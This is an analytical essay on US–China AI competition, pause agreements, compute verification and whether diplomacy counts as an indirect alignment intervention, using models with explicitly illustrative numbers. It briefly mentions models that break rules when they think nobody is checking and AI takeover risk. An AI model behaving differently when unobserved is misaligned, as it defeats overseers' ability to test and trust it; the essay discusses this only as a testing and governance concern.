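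Waiting too long to start is also risky. If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the firms in this model keep racing, because existing systems would stay dangerous throughout a long pause. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and only suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Unlike a company, which cares about profits, a government might also fear being conquered.

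### How a foreign rival changes the numbers

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes the leading country 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own AI. The other country starts six months behind and learns from the leader as well as from its own research. Gan took the main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not forecasts.

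| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No foreign rival, and the leader's companies slow down together | 6% |
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader goes as slowly as it can at a constant research share without losing its lead | 72% |
| The leader picks the safest constant research share that keeps its lead | 57% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
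| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

With no foreign rival, the leading country's companies would put only 0.06% of their computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If they went that slowly, a foreign rival would overtake the country after about 14 months. To stay ahead, its companies must use at least 0.85%, and the chance of catastrophe is then 72%.

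Comparing 6% with 72% is a little unfair, because the lower figure covers one country's AI and the higher one covers both. The rival's AI accounts for 59 of the 72 percentage points, and the leader's for only 13. In this case, the rival adds danger mostly through its own carelessness, and much less by frightening the leader into cutting corners. Even excellent American safety rules could therefore leave most of that risk in place.

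Slowing the leader could even increase the risk. One rule in Gan's model slows the leader whenever the monthly risk from its own AI gets too high. For the leader alone, the rule cuts the risk from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing, it raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up and build dangerous AI of its own.

The leader does better to pause for a year and shift its research computing to safety than to develop AI slowly throughout. The pause lowers the risk to 29%, almost as low as if both countries had paused for that year, but it uses up the whole lead. In this example, diplomacy adds little during the first 12 months and a great deal after that, because only a joint pause can continue without one country overtaking the other.

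All the figures for scenarios with a rival assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by using its own AI to defend everyone. If it can't, a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on what happens afterwards, which no one knows.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

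Even if both countries stop training more capable models, they will probably keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later will have more computing power to cheat with. In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it broke the agreement after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would then have about half as long to react, even though the gap between their models hadn't changed.

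Imperfect monitoring can be enough to discourage cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if the cheating is caught. A 32% chance of being caught makes cheating worth no more than keeping the agreement, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. A government might still refuse to rely on such monitoring, because a rival that cheated would go undetected 68% of the time.

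As the time to react shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of detecting cheating, and the expense eventually exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, that happens after about 19 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep pausing |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
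| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would probably do better in an open race, getting 55% of the control instead of half | 10.8 |

The last row is relevant to the debate over export controls. A follower that expects to lose an open race gains less from a pause, because the pause keeps it behind. If chip controls improve the United States' odds of winning, they could make China less willing to stay in an agreement. But they could also give inspectors more time, since cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Gan doesn't model the resentment that controls might cause, so the net effect is uncertain.

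An agreement between near equals is even harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### What inspectors would have to prove

During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Anthropic concedes, in a passage that Goldstein quotes, that training runs are far easier to hide than silos. To support a pause, the plan that Gan examines would therefore start with chips. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers could train large models only in audited ones.

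| What inspectors must show | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| Neither country has a large undeclared data centre | Chips are easy to move, and smugglers already trade in them |
| Declared data centres aren't secretly training better models | The same chips serve customers and run safety research |
| Unreleased models are no more capable than agreed | Only people inside the company can test them |
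| Both countries are doing the safety research they promised | Time and money spent don't guarantee useful results |
| Any cheating will come to light soon enough to answer it | The deadline gets shorter as computing power grows |

The time the leader has to respond to cheating shrinks as Gan's pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough on the first day, when the leader has 12 months, but a year later they would be too slow by more than a month, even with perfect evidence. The government also needs time to restart its own programme, and each month this takes shortens the period in which inspectors are fast enough by about four months.

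Fudan University doubts that any inspection could be complete, because thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI. This is a strong objection to banning all AI research but a weaker one to limiting frontier AI, which only a few developers have enough chips to build. Fudan's point about secrecy is harder to answer, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect AI on its classified military networks.

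Hostility makes this worse, because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to copy or attack it. Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses and leaves out this security risk, so the example probably makes agreement look easier than it would be. Evaluators who already work inside American companies could help develop methods that reveal less. The two governments would also have to agree on which models count as frontier models before inspectors could tell whether anyone had built a forbidden one. Triolo expected them to try to agree on a definition in September.

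## Does diplomacy count as an indirect alignment intervention?

Diplomacy might be an indirect alignment intervention, meaning an action that makes aligned AI more likely by changing developers' circumstances instead of their technical methods. For example, a foundation with an alignment budget could fund meetings between American and Chinese officials instead of research on how models acquire their goals. Whether the meetings qualify depends on what counts as working on alignment, and people in the field use the word in several ways.

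### Three definitions

On a narrow definition, only technical work on a system's goals and behaviour counts as alignment work. This fits Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Like a human assistant, an aligned system can try hard to help and still make mistakes. Diplomacy can't be alignment work in this sense, because a treaty doesn't change what a model is trying to do until someone trains the model differently.

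On a causal definition, anything that makes aligned systems more likely counts as an indirect alignment intervention. This broad definition seems more natural under accounts of alignment that define success partly by outcomes. For example, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes avoiding "a bad form of AI takeover" in its definition of success. Two governments could help prevent such a takeover without any technical advance.

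On a middle definition, an action counts if it works through a specific, checkable change in how developers align and test their models. One such change is getting developers to accept the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax, which is mostly a job for researchers, and getting developers to pay it, which may require coordination. Rohin Shah notes that policy work has two jobs in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), helping developers pay the tax and helping society handle AI's impacts. So even someone who defines alignment narrowly can see a treaty as a way to get more of it.

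### Four cases

| Case | Narrow | Causal | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty requiring safety tests | No | Yes | Yes, if developers change their tests to comply |
| A crisis hotline | No | Possibly | Only if incident reports change how developers train or test |
| A trade deal that lowers hostility | No | Yes, if calmer governments put less pressure on developers | No |
| Visas for safety researchers | No, though the researchers' own work does | Yes | Yes, if their work changes a developer's methods |

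A treaty is the easiest case to judge. Suppose the United States and China required every frontier developer to spend 30 days testing whether a new model breaks rules when it thinks nobody is checking. Inspectors could compare developers' test records from before and after the treaty took effect. The tests would help show whether a model is trustworthy. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this "the assurance problem" and says it may be much harder than alignment itself. But testing a model doesn't align it, so the treaty would also have to specify what a developer must do when a model fails.

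A hotline mostly belongs to Shah's second category, handling impacts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This could prevent a war without changing how developers test their models. Under the middle definition, the hotline would count as an indirect alignment intervention if, for example, each report required developers in both countries to check their own models for the same fault.

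The hotline was also easier to get than a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit began, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Governments may be most willing to accept diplomacy that requires the least from their developers.

Visas work more like research grants. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) counts support for technical work, such as funding, among "alignment efforts", and a visa can support that work by letting a researcher take a job doing it. A foundation could check how many researchers who received visas joined safety teams, and whether those teams adopted their methods. A visa would achieve much less if the government then barred foreign staff from the best models, as the US Commerce Department did at Anthropic in June 2026.

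An indirect alignment intervention might involve diplomacy and reduce tension. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, suggests scientific collaboration on safety as one possible way for countries to build trust and race less. But an intervention doesn't have to do either, since a country can issue visas without negotiating with anyone.

### Coal, holiday decorations and pandas

The trade deal shows how broad the causal definition is. At the September summit, according to the Associated Press, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for roughly $30 billion of goods. Most of the cuts were for things like farm products and holiday decorations. China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* reports that two Chinese pandas were going to an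 American zoo and that both sides said the summit had helped smooth tensions.

If both sides were right, and if tension makes developers hurry, then the coal, the decorations and the pandas all made aligned AI slightly more likely. The causal definition may be correct in counting them as indirect alignment interventions, but it gives the foundation no reason to prefer a testing treaty to any of them.

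The definition is also hard to apply in advance. Supporters and critics of chip export controls disagree about whether the controls make developers more careful or less, and therefore about whether they are an alignment intervention or a threat to alignment. A foundation would have to settle that dispute before using the definition, and would then no longer need it.

The middle definition also has a weakness, because some valuable work is hard to check. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that cooperation between countries and AI laboratories might require a peaceful political climate. It recommends keeping relations friendly, or putting the most cooperative measures in place while peace lasts. A foundation that paid only for measurable changes in testing could neglect the years of meetings that make a treaty possible. Developers could also satisfy a checkable rule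 without learning anything, by running the same shallow test for 30 days instead of ten.

### Tension as a risk factor

Interstate tension is better described as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor, which raises many risks without being one itself. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from heart attacks but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

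Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that eliminating it for a century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Since he puts the total at about one in six, war would account for up to 1.7 percentage points. His guess covers every way that war could endanger humanity, so we can't use it to estimate how much tension shortens safety tests.

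Diplomacy may reduce the danger from AI without being alignment work, just as a cigarette tax prevents heart attacks without being cardiology. Judging diplomacy only by its effect on AI could undervalue it, because it may also reduce the danger from nuclear weapons and pandemics, much as the tax also prevents cancer.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply much the same distinction to AI. Their direct risks are ways a misaligned system too powerful to stop might come into use, for instance because its developers failed to notice the misalignment. They also list "hazardous social conditions" that make those events more likely, starting with unsafe development races, in which each team may move resources from safety to capability even if it understands the alignment problem.

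They also expect a race to make security against leaks harder to build, and think a losing military might deliberately deploy a dangerous system to overthrow its competitors by force. Hostility between states matters most for the second danger, because a company losing customers has little reason to attack anyone.

ARCHES supports treating races as a cause of misaligned AI, but it gives weaker support for diplomacy as an intervention. Critch and Krueger write about competing "teams", which could be two companies in the same country, and the 29 research directions they examine are technical.

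### Multiplying the links

A risk factor matters only as much as its effects, which a simple product can estimate:

benefit = fall in tension × states' share of the pressure × response of safety effort × fall in risk per unit of effort

Tension has no natural unit, so in this example a 20% fall in tension means that states put 20% less pressure on developers to hurry. All the numbers are invented.

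Suppose diplomacy achieves this 20% fall, and states are responsible for 30% of the pressure on developers. Total pressure then falls by 6%. If developers do 0.5% more safety work for each 1% fall in pressure, safety work rises by 3%. If each extra 1% of safety work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the chance falls by 0.3 points, say from 10% to 9.7%.

| Invented case | Fall in tension | States' share of pressure | Extra safety work per 1% less pressure | Fall in risk per 1% more work (points) | Total fall in risk (points) |
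|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Companies cause nearly all the pressure | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| The same, but tension disappears completely | 100% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| The extra work does little for alignment | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the third row, states cause so little of the pressure that even perfect friendship between the two countries has only half the effect of the modest thaw in the first row, and better diplomacy can't make up the difference.

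Nobody knows the true values, and nobody can tell from the documents AI companies publish how much of the pressure comes from states. Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists gives a hint about the third number. Respondents who expected a rival planned only 3.4% fewer precautions. If AI developers behaved like that, removing all the pressure would raise safety work by about 3.5%, or 0.035% for each 1% of pressure removed. The benefit in the starting example would then fall from 0.3 points to 0.02. But Hill and Stein also found much larger effects on the quality of finished work, so the survey may understate the response.

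A treaty on testing could reduce risk much more than a thaw because it would change safety work directly, so the first two links don't limit its effect. If it raised safety work by 20%, the risk would fall by 2 points. But if the treaty had only a 10% chance of happening, its expected benefit would be 0.2 points, less than the thaw's 0.3. If the thaw raised the treaty's chances from 10% to 25%, that would add 0.3 points to the thaw's expected benefit, doubling it. The best case for general diplomacy may therefore be that it leads to specific agreements.

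Governments conduct most diplomacy, so a foundation can claim only a small part of its effect on risk. If the foundation's meetings produced 1% of the thaw in the starting example, they would lower the risk by 0.003 points. Paying for a 0.03% increase in developers' safety work would achieve the same reduction, so the foundation should fund the meetings only if they cost less.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the links change together. During a crisis over Taiwan, the states' share of the pressure might rise from 30% to 80%, and the same 20% fall in tension would be worth 0.8 points. A hotline that stopped such a crisis from growing could therefore do more for alignment than the table of four cases suggests, though its effect would be very hard to check. Hostility may also matter only above a threshold, as in one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, so a small drop in hostility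 could have no effect or a large one.

### If the companies keep racing

Better relations between governments would not reduce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The product accounts for this by including the states' share of the pressure, but it may still overstate the benefit of diplomacy, because it assumes that the two kinds of pressure add up. If a competitor's launch would push a company to release a model after 20 days of testing, and a Pentagon deadline would allow 30, the company would release after 20 days with or without the Pentagon's deadline. If the Pentagon's deadline allowed 20 days and the competitor's launch allowed 30, removing the Pentagon's deadline would add ten days of testing.

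This objection is serious for a trade deal but much less so for a treaty. If every developer in both countries had to test for 30 days, no company would fall behind a rival in either country by testing. The American government could impose the same rule on its own companies without China's agreement, but opponents would argue that Chinese developers would use the extra month to catch up. A treaty would address that concern by holding Chinese developers to the same rule.

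### Peace and chips

Calmer relations could also speed up AI development. If the United States sold China more advanced chips as part of a settlement, Chinese developers could train stronger models sooner, and safety researchers everywhere would have less time to prepare. In the invented example, if the settlement lowered the risk by 0.3 points by making testing less hurried, but the extra chips raised it by 0.4, the settlement would do net harm.

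A thaw doesn't have to include more chip sales, though. Most of the tariff cuts the two countries discussed in September were for non-sensitive goods. If the American government did decide to allow more chip sales, it could ask for something in return, such as a promise that the buyers would run agreed safety tests and let outsiders see the results. The deal would then exchange trade for a specific change in testing, so it would count as an indirect alignment intervention under the middle definition.

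### Does the name matter?

Peace between nuclear powers is worth having whether or not it counts as an alignment intervention, and governments shouldn't need a theory of alignment before they talk to each other. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns against assuming that solving alignment would be enough to prevent disaster, since people could still use aligned systems for selfish ends. Diplomacy might prevent a war between two countries whose weapons did exactly what their owners wanted, and that would be very valuable even if it had no effect on alignment.

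Whether diplomacy is called alignment work matters more to people who have promised to spend money or time on alignment. If they count any diplomacy, they may pay for summits that would have happened anyway while safety researchers go without funding. They may also define alignment too narrowly, as only technical work, and turn down a testing treaty that would have made every developer do more of that work. The middle definition avoids both mistakes reasonably well, as long as people don't take "not alignment" to mean "not important".

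Calling friendly relations with China alignment work could also politicize alignment research. Critch and Krueger's list of hazardous social conditions includes poor public discussion of AI's existential risks. Discussion could suffer in this way if the subject became closely linked to one political side, as climate change has. Voters who want a tougher policy towards Beijing might then distrust alignment research.
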